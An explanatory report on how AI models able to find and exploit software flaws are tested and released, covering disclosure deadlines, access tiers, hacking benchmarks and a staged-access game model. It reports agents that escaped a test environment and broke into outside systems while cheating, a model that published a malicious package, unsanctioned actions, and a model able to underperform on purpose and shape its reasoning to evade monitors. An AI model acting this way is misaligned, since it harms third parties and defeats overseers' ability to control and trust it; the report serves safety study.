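# Releasing AI models that can find and exploit software flaws: immediate release with later fixes, or staged access

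## What these models do and how they can be released

Some AI models can find unknown security flaws in software and write working attacks on them, with little or no human help. This ability is as useful to defenders as it is to attackers, so a company that trains such a model has to decide who can use it and in what order. It can release the model to everyone and fix problems afterward, or it can start with selected defenders, giving them some time to fix their software before attackers have anything as capable.

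OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced this decision in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and built an attack that ran commands on the computer running the browser once the browser opened a single file. The company released Astra to the public on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) but kept the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

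### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the software should prevent. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the software's maker does not know about it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, for example, how the AI company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and used to run many firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it remotely. Anthropic reported it to OpenBSD's maintainers (the people responsible for a piece of software, often unpaid volunteers when the code is open-source), and they wrote a patch.

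A patch in the maintainers' copy of the code doesn't yet protect users. Someone has to test it, because a fix can break working systems. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, cites the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. Then the maintainers release the patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. A firewall remains as easy to crash as before until its owner installs the update.

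An attacker who finds the same flaw shares only the first of these steps with the defender. After discovery the attacker needs a working exploit and a target, and can skip the testing and the waiting. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, put numbers on the difference. Their model runs in rounds of one week, and each step succeeds in a given week with some probability κ, so that a step takes 1/κ weeks on average and a whole path takes the sum over its steps. For Mythos Preview they use 0.31 for discovery, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping adds one week. On those rates the two sides need, on average:

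$$\text{attacker, to a working exploit: } \frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.26}\approx 7 \text{ weeks}$$

$$\text{defender, to a shipped patch: } \frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.31}+\frac{1}{0.37}+1\approx 10 \text{ weeks}$$

Installing the fix on every machine then takes about nine more weeks. Landolt and colleagues derive this estimate from the software sector's average repair time of 63 days.

However, who finishes first depends on the speed of each step as well as the number of steps. With the rates for GPT-4o, a much older and weaker model, the same calculation gives about 35 weeks for the defender to ship a patch and about 39 for the attacker to finish an exploit. The attacker finishes first only from around Claude Opus 4.5, and the lead widens with Mythos Preview because that model's largest estimated improvement is in writing exploits. For all five models in the paper, a working exploit exists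 before the patch is fully installed. The rates are rough estimates from a panel of five "experts", all of them one language model playing different roles and reading benchmark results, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the number of weeks.

Attackers also have a second route once a patch ships. They can compare the old and new versions of the program, a technique called diffing, to see what changed and so where the flaw was. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to others and users having it installed, and every machine without the update is exposed during it. In *Policy and Disclosure*, written for Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, Silvanovich (2026) now treats the time from patch to exploit as roughly zero. The weekly rate in Landolt and colleagues' model implies more than three weeks for this step, which looks like far more time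 than defenders have.

Part of the patch gap can pass before users have anything to install. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes an "upstream" gap, in which, for example, a chip maker has fixed its driver but device makers have not yet added the fix to their own updates. According to Just Security, another law and policy publication, a patch is usually installed weeks to months after its release.

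### Coordinated disclosure and its deadline

Coordinated disclosure is the standard compromise between publishing a software flaw immediately, which helps attackers, and only reporting it privately, which lets the software's maker delay fixing it. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker and publishes it only after it is fixed or an agreed deadline passes.

The usual deadline is 90 days. Google Project Zero (2019) defended it as ambitious but achievable, argued that it gives vendors an incentive to improve their repair work, and cited one vendor whose response time had become 40% faster. From 2021, if a vendor finished a fix within the deadline, the team allowed another 30 days for users to install it. The economic models of disclosure that Landolt and colleagues review also support a deadline between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, which gives the vendor time to write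 a patch but still pushes it to start.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* describes the company's reporting process. A human researcher first confirms what the model found. The company then sends the maintainer a report, with a candidate patch if it has one, and agrees on a pace before sending many findings to one project. If the maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic shortens the target for a patch or workaround to seven days.

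According to Landolt and colleagues, such a deadline protects people under three conditions. Attackers must not already know the flaw, the maker must patch it before others rediscover it, and turning a released patch into an exploit must take longer than installing the patch. Capable models weaken all three. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* (2026) describes a case in which the agreed period of secrecy lasted only hours because third parties had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No distributor of the software had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. This is a single case, but Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports, without giving a rate, that rediscovery is becoming more common.

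Both organisations responded in November 2026 by shortening their deadlines. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after a report, whether or not a fix exists, and will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It chose a gradual schedule because vendors warned that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some companies might give up on a deadline they could not meet. Anthropic is moving faster, and for reports from 1 January 2027 it allows 30 days for high- or critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest. It makes exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard.

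Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about what to do once a patch is out. Silvanovich has dropped the extra 30-day wait before publishing details, arguing that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately and that a quiet period gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits before publishing full technical details, though it has cut the wait from 45 days to 30. Silvanovich's argument is hard to answer when the attacker has a strong model. The wait probably still slows attackers who lack one, and its value depends on how many of them remain.

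### Two meanings of deploy-then-patch

In "immediate release with later fixes", the word "fixes" can mean two quite different things, and arguments about release often switch between them.

One kind of later fix repairs the model's own safeguards: the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the classifiers that flag dangerous exchanges, the monitoring, and the controls on accounts. People find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past these protections, and the developer closes them. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the change reaches every user without anyone installing anything. OpenAI planned for such repairs with Astra. It retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and promised a round-the-clock team to deal with new ones.

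The other repair is fixing the flaws that the model exposes in other people's software. The model's developer can report a flaw and suggest a patch, but the software's maintainers have to accept and ship it, and users have to install it. Just Security points out that the software industry has long expected companies to ship products first and fix vulnerabilities later. That practice was tolerable while finding and exploiting a flaw took skill and time.

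We can therefore infer little about how quickly vulnerable software will be patched from how quickly a developer fixes its model's safeguards. If a developer closes a jailbreak on Tuesday, an exploit that somebody wrote with it on Monday still works against every machine whose owner has not installed a fix.

Most releases combine deploy-then-patch with staged access, in which successive groups get the model, usually defenders first and the public later or never. OpenAI released Astra to the public with safeguards it expected to keep adjusting, and gave a few testers the functions it withheld from the public. Astra had also found two zero-days during an evaluation, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its limits would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses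 trying to secure their systems.

### The range of release options

Developers have six main options, which run here from the most open to the most closed.

| Option | Who gets what | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model's parameters, run it unobserved and remove its safeguards | No. Copies remain in other people's hands |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone can use the model on the developer's servers, within its safeguards | Mostly. The developer can tighten safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model |
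| Public service, some cyber functions withheld | Anyone can use the general model; approved users also get the advanced cyber functions | Mostly, and the developer can withdraw the cyber functions without touching the rest |
| Verified users only | People and organisations that pass a check of who they are and what work they do | Yes, account by account, if the developer notices the misuse |
| Named partners only | Organisations that the developer has picked | Yes, by ending their access |
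| Internal use only | The developer's own staff and systems | There is no outside access to withdraw |

Every release option except open weights lets the developer shut off access later. Doing so stops only future use. It does not recall an exploit that a user has already written or a list of flaws that a user has already compiled, so "yes" in the last column always slightly overstates the developer's control. Access is also much easier to widen than to narrow, which is a large part of the appeal of starting small. A developer that starts with partners can add users the next month if it finds no trouble, but if it starts with the public, attackers will already have had access by the time it finds any.

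The second and third options overlap, because safeguards that stop a model from writing exploits in effect withhold a cyber function from everybody. Under the third option, some people outside the developer still get the function, so the developer needs a way to choose them. Standing programmes for this, known as trusted access, include OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced another, Fairwind, for selected cloud customers, government agencies and security partners.

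A developer can also use several options in turn for one family of models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to named partners under the name Project Glasswing and did not plan to make that model generally available. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that a safer version of Mythos followed in June, and since October security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks have been able to apply for a later version, Mythos 5.1.

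Internal use carries its own risks. While OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym internally, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. Keeping a model internal also doesn't make the world's software more secure unless the developer itself looks for flaws and reports them.

### From GPT-2 to 2026

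The phrase "staged release" dates from 2019, when OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, over nine months. The post *Staged release* explains that the term then meant releasing a less powerful version first and using the time before the full release to notice problems. Everyone got the same version at each stage, and the last stage was irreversible. The term has since become vaguer. In the cyber releases of 2026, the stages differ mostly in who has access, and the model may be the same throughout.

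That later sense comes more from "structured access", a framework the researcher Toby Shevlane set out in 2022. The developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model through an interface it controls, so it can give different users different permissions and revoke them later. Landolt and colleagues build on both ideas and also ask how long the first group should have the model to itself.

The main events of 2026 ran as follows.

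- February: OpenAI deploys the first model that it treats as High in cyber ability, the level below Critical in its safety framework.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives Mythos Preview to named partners only.
- June: Anthropic releases a safer version of Mythos.
- 22 June: Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports stronger tools for approved organisations, in a month when a US government crackdown on Anthropic unsettles cyber defenders.
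- 7 August: OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) discloses that Astra may have reached the Critical level, and the company slows its release.
- 11 August: Moon (2026), in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, reports a second, higher tier in Daybreak.
- 1 September: OpenAI concludes that Astra does meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.
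- 3 September: OpenAI releases the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra.
- 6 October: Anthropic expands its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers.
- 5 November: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber for a small number of approved customers, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.
- 13 November: Silvanovich announces Project Zero's move towards a 30-day deadline.
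- 16 November: Anthropic announces its own deadlines of 30 and 45 days.

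## Testing a model's hacking ability before release

A developer has to find out what a model can do before choosing how to release it. The large AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for extra precautions. The cyber thresholds are all defined in words rather than as test scores, so the developer runs a range of hacking tests and judges whether the results meet the threshold's wording.

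### The thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. (Hardened targets have extra defences that make a flaw difficult to exploit even after someone has found it.) According to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*, OpenAI says future models might, for example, write working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with stealthy espionage campaigns.

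According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model meets the definition of Critical if it can find and write working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. Critical differs from High mainly in that the targets are better defended and the model needs less human help.

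OpenAI has to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs safeguards during development, so it has to restrict what its own staff and training systems do with the model.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its cyber threshold where a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. If a model reaches that threshold, the framework calls for tighter security around its weights and, before general release, a documented case that the safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had no formal cyber threshold. It listed the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks as something to keep investigating, and named tiered access and phased releases as possible responses.

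Companies can therefore reach different decisions about similar models. In August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing Astra down, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### What the tests measure

The tests cover different parts of an attack, and a high score on one is little guide to how a model will do on the others. CyberGym covers the easiest part. CyberMaterial explains that it tests whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability, which means triggering the flaw but not necessarily gaining anything from it. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. These scores are so high and so close together that a developer can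 no longer learn much from CyberGym about which of the models is dangerous.

ExploitGym goes further than CyberGym and measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The version that OpenAI used for Astra has 869 challenges, with 502 from ordinary programs written in C and C++, 181 from V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 186 from the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must run its own code on a separate target machine and retrieve a secret string, with no credit for partial progress. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

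*ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced the test, reported that Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Later scores come from OpenAI's announcements, as reported in Neowin, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

| Model | When reported | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Original paper | 120 exploits, about 13% of 898 tasks |
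| Claude Mythos Preview | Original paper | 157 exploits, about 17% of 898 tasks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | 39.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | November 2026 | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | 48.5% |

These scores are not directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Cyber is newer than GPT-5.5-Cyber but scored seven points lower, most likely because the test became stricter in between. The version used for Astra keeps the model offline throughout and requires it to exploit the intended flaw. The copy OpenAI ran in July did not check for the intended flaw, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges, so some earlier scores may include shortcuts. The safest comparison is between models in the same announcement, where GPT-6 Cyber scored 16 points higher than its predecessor. Bot Mutiny also reports a larger test on Linux, in which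 GPT-6 Cyber wrote exploits for 948 flaws and the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same tools, wrote them for 166.

ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8 and gives credit for partial progress. The grader looks for 16 separate signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and its score is the average over all 41:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{41}\sum_{i=1}^{41}c_i,\qquad c_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any attempt at flaw } i \text{ runs arbitrary code}\\ \dfrac{\text{distinct signs reached}}{16} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

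Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI thinks this result may be inflated because the flaws are old enough to have appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and exploited that one instead.

OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on it. Some of the drop from 100% surely comes from Astra no longer having remembered answers to use. Part of it may also come from the scoring, because OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of arbitrary code execution and doesn't mention partial credit.

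Other tests measure whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, and that no earlier model had finished. A difference of one run in ten is far too small to rank the two models. It is more informative that both finished at all, since an intrusion can fail at any of the 32 steps. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, has similar long scenarios of its own. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate on them was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

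Irregular's FrontierCyber suite is closer to what an attacker would do. The model gets a goal and a real, current piece of software or hardware, with no planted flaw and no suggested route. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions aren't very accurate. Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium and 39% of the Hard. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top category, Elite. Irregular also estimated that, at the same price per token, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, which matters to an attacker with many targets and a limited budget.

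### What the scores leave out

A real attacker has to deal with people and software looking for intruders, but most of these tests include no defenders. Irregular does test evasion, the ability to avoid detection, and it is the one area where Astra barely improved on Sol, scoring 52% compared with 51%. The tests therefore show a much bigger gain in breaking into a system than in staying undetected there.

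Test targets can also be easier than real ones. ExploitBench uses only the browser's JavaScript engine. In one FrontierCyber case, Astra found a new flaw in a browser and used it to run code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what a web page can do. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past the sandbox.

Scores also depend on how much time and how many tokens the model is given. A model that fails with one budget may succeed with ten times as much, so a failure shows only that the model didn't succeed under those conditions. But scores can overstate how much help the public version would give ordinary users, because developers usually test with safeguards reduced or off.

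A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing. This weakens the case for trusting a low score from a future model, and a low score is what a developer would use to justify a release with fewer precautions. It is not evidence that Astra held back in the hacking tests, where its scores were already alarming.

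### How OpenAI reached its decision on Astra

OpenAI first acted before it knew whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability, and said so publicly the next day. This low standard of evidence makes sense for a threshold that governs development. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent weeks training and testing a possibly Critical model under controls meant for a weaker one.

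OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Many of these jobs were still on hold on 18 August, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) appeared. The company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. (Alignment means getting a model to do what its developers intend.)

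This is separate from the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face incident, although the two overlap in practice. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, until 28 August, when it restarted the run under new requirements.

The strongest evidence for changing the decision from "cannot rule out" to "meets" came from two long experiments on real, hardened software, because these most closely matched the wording of the threshold. The perfect ExploitBench score can't have influenced the decision much, given OpenAI's own doubts about it. The results on recent flaws were better evidence than that score.

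In both experiments, Astra got a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and could run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. OpenAI's security experts monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the model away from dead ends. In one experiment, Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts noticed that this build of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other experiment, Astra attacked the kernel of a hardened operating system and within 12 hours had an exploit that turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

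Irregular's results are somewhat at odds with OpenAI's. Irregular saw zero-days in browsers, phones and databases, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings could be right, since OpenAI gave the model many helpers and a lot of time, and the testers may define "hardened" differently.

Still, the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI has described full success on one browser and one operating system.

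The designation assumes that similar effort would work on other targets. That seems reasonable, because both of these were widely used and hardened. Wrongly rating a Critical model as High would also leave a model that is very capable at hacking under weak controls, which is worse than delaying a product by rating a High model as Critical.

### When the test itself causes harm

Cyber tests are dangerous to run because the developer weakens a capable model's refusals and tells it to break into something. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the ExploitGym test. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. According to OpenAI (2026), they also used exposed credentials for four accounts on other services and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype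 that OpenAI never intended to release.

The immediate cause was that the test environment was not as sealed as OpenAI thought. The agents found previously unknown flaws in a service inside it and used them to reach the internet. Their written reasoning suggests that they were trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Earlier training had probably made the cheating worse, since it had rewarded similar behavior. Many of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the secret string they needed, because they were trying to satisfy a further check that OpenAI's copy of the test didn't include.

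OpenAI also missed or failed to act on warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent with internet access it wasn't allowed to have. In early July, the company dealt with a related security problem without understanding what the agents had been doing, then resumed the tests. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

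The incident prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models could do this without escaping the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran it, had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access.

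The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was in a real company's systems and carried on. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its planned action would be wrong on the real internet, then talked itself back into thinking that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.
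- A newer research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

This order is encouraging, but Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three uncontrolled cases. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also described two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

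The later view looks more accurate, partly because of tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in those tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Mythos 5. The testers had deliberately given the models internet access, so a false belief about being offline can't explain these actions.

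Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a test, exploited a flaw in an outside service and made unauthorised changes to another company's systems, The Next Web (2026) reports. Meta blamed a setup error by Irregular. In a Reuters report carried by Shepparton News, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", which suggests that one tester's mistake can affect several developers. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked who inside the company authorises tests with reduced guardrails.

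### Containing the model

OpenAI and Anthropic both concluded that they had relied too much on the test environment's isolation. OpenAI now isolates risky jobs from the internet so that a single breach should not be enough to get out. It encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of a model made during training, and limits who can use them. New versions must pass an alignment test before staff can use them as coding agents, and their use is restricted at first.

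OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors run on every token a model produces and pass suspicious activity to automated investigators that use more computing power. If the investigators flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

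OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would detect a new incident, because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from investigating this one. The monitors also depend partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information.

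Anthropic paused its cyber tests and added a classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape the environment before they run. It also asked outside testers to adopt a set of practices:

- Check before every test that the environment is sealed, and have the model try to break out under close supervision.
- Make sure that each task can be solved, since models tend to look for other routes when it can't.
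- State limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
- Monitor each run live and stop it if the model goes out of scope.

Most of this costs little compared with training a model, and the instruction about wording costs nothing. The harder trade-off is between safety and realism, because testing in a sealed environment with an explicit list of permitted targets is safer but reveals less about what a model would do on the open internet.

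Developers can also try to train the behaviour away. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The difference is large, but the test was modelled closely on a known failure. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

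### Whether keeping a model internal makes it safe

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether some models were too dangerous to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very difficult to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, others wanted to stop training new ones, and some thought the problem was fixable. Staff also feared that executives would put profit first.

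OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Anthropic sells access to models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the events of the summer support it. An internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes another model that Anthropic did not plan to release but was using extensively for coding, agentic work and generating data. Such a model works close to the company's own code and systems, where a misaligned action could do a lot of harm.

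The model could also be stolen. Anthropic judged Mythos capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, reported that a handful of outsiders had been using Mythos Preview through a contractor's system since its launch to selected partners. Anthropic said it was investigating.

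Keeping a model internal denies access to the public, the largest group of potential misusers. This is a substantial benefit when the model can write zero-day exploits. Restricting access does much less to prevent the model's own unauthorised actions, which depend on alignment, containment and monitoring whether or not anyone outside can use it.

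## Why a head start can help defenders

A developer that knows its model can write working attacks has to judge whether giving defenders the model first is worth the delay for everyone else. Long before AI models could find flaws, economists studied the similar problem of how long to keep a reported vulnerability secret while the software's maker writes a patch.

### The older result on disclosure

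*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner, acting for the public, who sets a protected period before a flaw is disclosed, and a software maker that then decides when to release a patch. Without a deadline, the maker typically releases the patch later than is best for society, because its customers bear much of the damage from an attack. A deadline gives the maker a reason to release it sooner.

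Arora and colleagues found that the best deadline for disclosing a flaw lies between immediate publication and permanent secrecy, and that the planner who sets it shortens it to get the patch out sooner. They also found that a longer protected period doesn't always produce a better patch.

This reasoning assumes that secrecy keeps the flaw from attackers. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) modeled a hacker who has to spend money looking for zero-days, and showed that disclosure can be the best policy only when looking is cheap. In that case the hacker would have attacked anyway, so disclosure helps them little, whereas when looking is expensive, it reveals a flaw they would probably not have found.

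AI models make it easy to search for software flaws. Landolt and colleagues conclude that secrecy about individual flaws is losing its value, and that the main advantage defenders can still have is a better model than attackers have. The company that trains the model controls who gets that advantage.

### The release game

Landolt and colleagues treat the release decision as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and chooses W, the number of weeks that only the defender has the new model. If W is zero, the defender and attacker get the model at the same time. The developer can also choose an embargo, which keeps the model from both.

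The window determines how quickly the attacker works. If κ is the chance of completing a step in a given week, the attacker's rates in week t are:

$$\kappa_{\text{attacker}}(t)=\begin{cases}\kappa_{\text{old}} & \text{if } t<W\\ \kappa_{\text{new}} & \text{if } t\ge W\end{cases}$$

The defender has the new rates from the start, unless there is an embargo. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week, and the game lasts 48 weeks. Once the attacker has a working exploit, it can use it every week. If the patch ships in week s, the damage from an attack in week t is:

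$$\text{damage}(t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{before the patch ships}\\ 1-\min\bigl(1,\;0.11\,(t-s)\bigr) & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

One unit of damage is therefore a week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. After the patch ships, weekly damage falls by about a ninth of a unit each week as users install it, and reaches zero after about nine weeks.

Finally, the developer weighs the defender's welfare, u, against the cost of waiting:

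$$U(W)=u(W)-0.05\,W$$

Welfare is a negative number that combines the expected damage with a small penalty for each action the defender takes. Under an embargo, the delay penalty applies for all 48 weeks. To solve the game, Landolt and colleagues work backwards from the last week, finding each side's best move in every situation, and then compare the developer's payoff for every possible window.

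### A race over one flaw

A simpler calculation shows where the benefit comes from. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the attacker needs about 7.1 weeks to build an exploit and the defender about 10.2 to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model in the paper, its rates fall to 0.22 for discovery and 0.14 for writing an exploit:

$$\frac{1}{0.22}+\frac{1}{0.14}\approx 11.7 \text{ weeks}$$

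A defender with Opus 4.6 would also be slower, with rates of 0.22 for discovery, 0.24 for writing a patch and 0.29 for testing it:

$$\frac{1}{0.22}+\frac{1}{0.24}+\frac{1}{0.29}+1\approx 13.2 \text{ weeks}$$

The table gives the four possible pairings. Its figures are rough calculations from the paper's rates, not results of the full game. The last column shows the total damage from one flaw, assuming each event happens exactly at its average time and the attacker doesn't work backwards from the patch.

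| Attacker has | Defender has | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | Week 7.1 | Week 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | Week 11.7 | Week 13.2 | 6.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Week 11.7 | Week 10.2 | 3.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Week 7.1 | Week 13.2 | 10.6 |

The attacker finishes the exploit before the defender ships the patch whenever both sides have the same model. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the patch ships about a week and a half before the exploit is ready, and the damage is less than half what it would be if both had it.

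The damage doesn't fall to zero, because only about a sixth of machines have the patch when the attacker is ready. A head start mostly removes the weeks in which an exploit exists and a patch doesn't, and does much less about slow installation. Because the benefit comes mostly from removing those weeks, a head start still helps if attackers can turn a patch into an exploit immediately, as Silvanovich assumes. The damage in the third row would then be about 4.5, still well below 7.6.

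These are averages, and each step depends on luck, so the attacker would still win some races in the third row and lose some in the first.

### Results of the full game

The full game gives a similar result. When both sides switch from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview at the same time, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare barely changes, from −13.79 to −13.22. Better models speed up the defender, but they also give the attacker an exploit earlier, and users don't install patches any faster.

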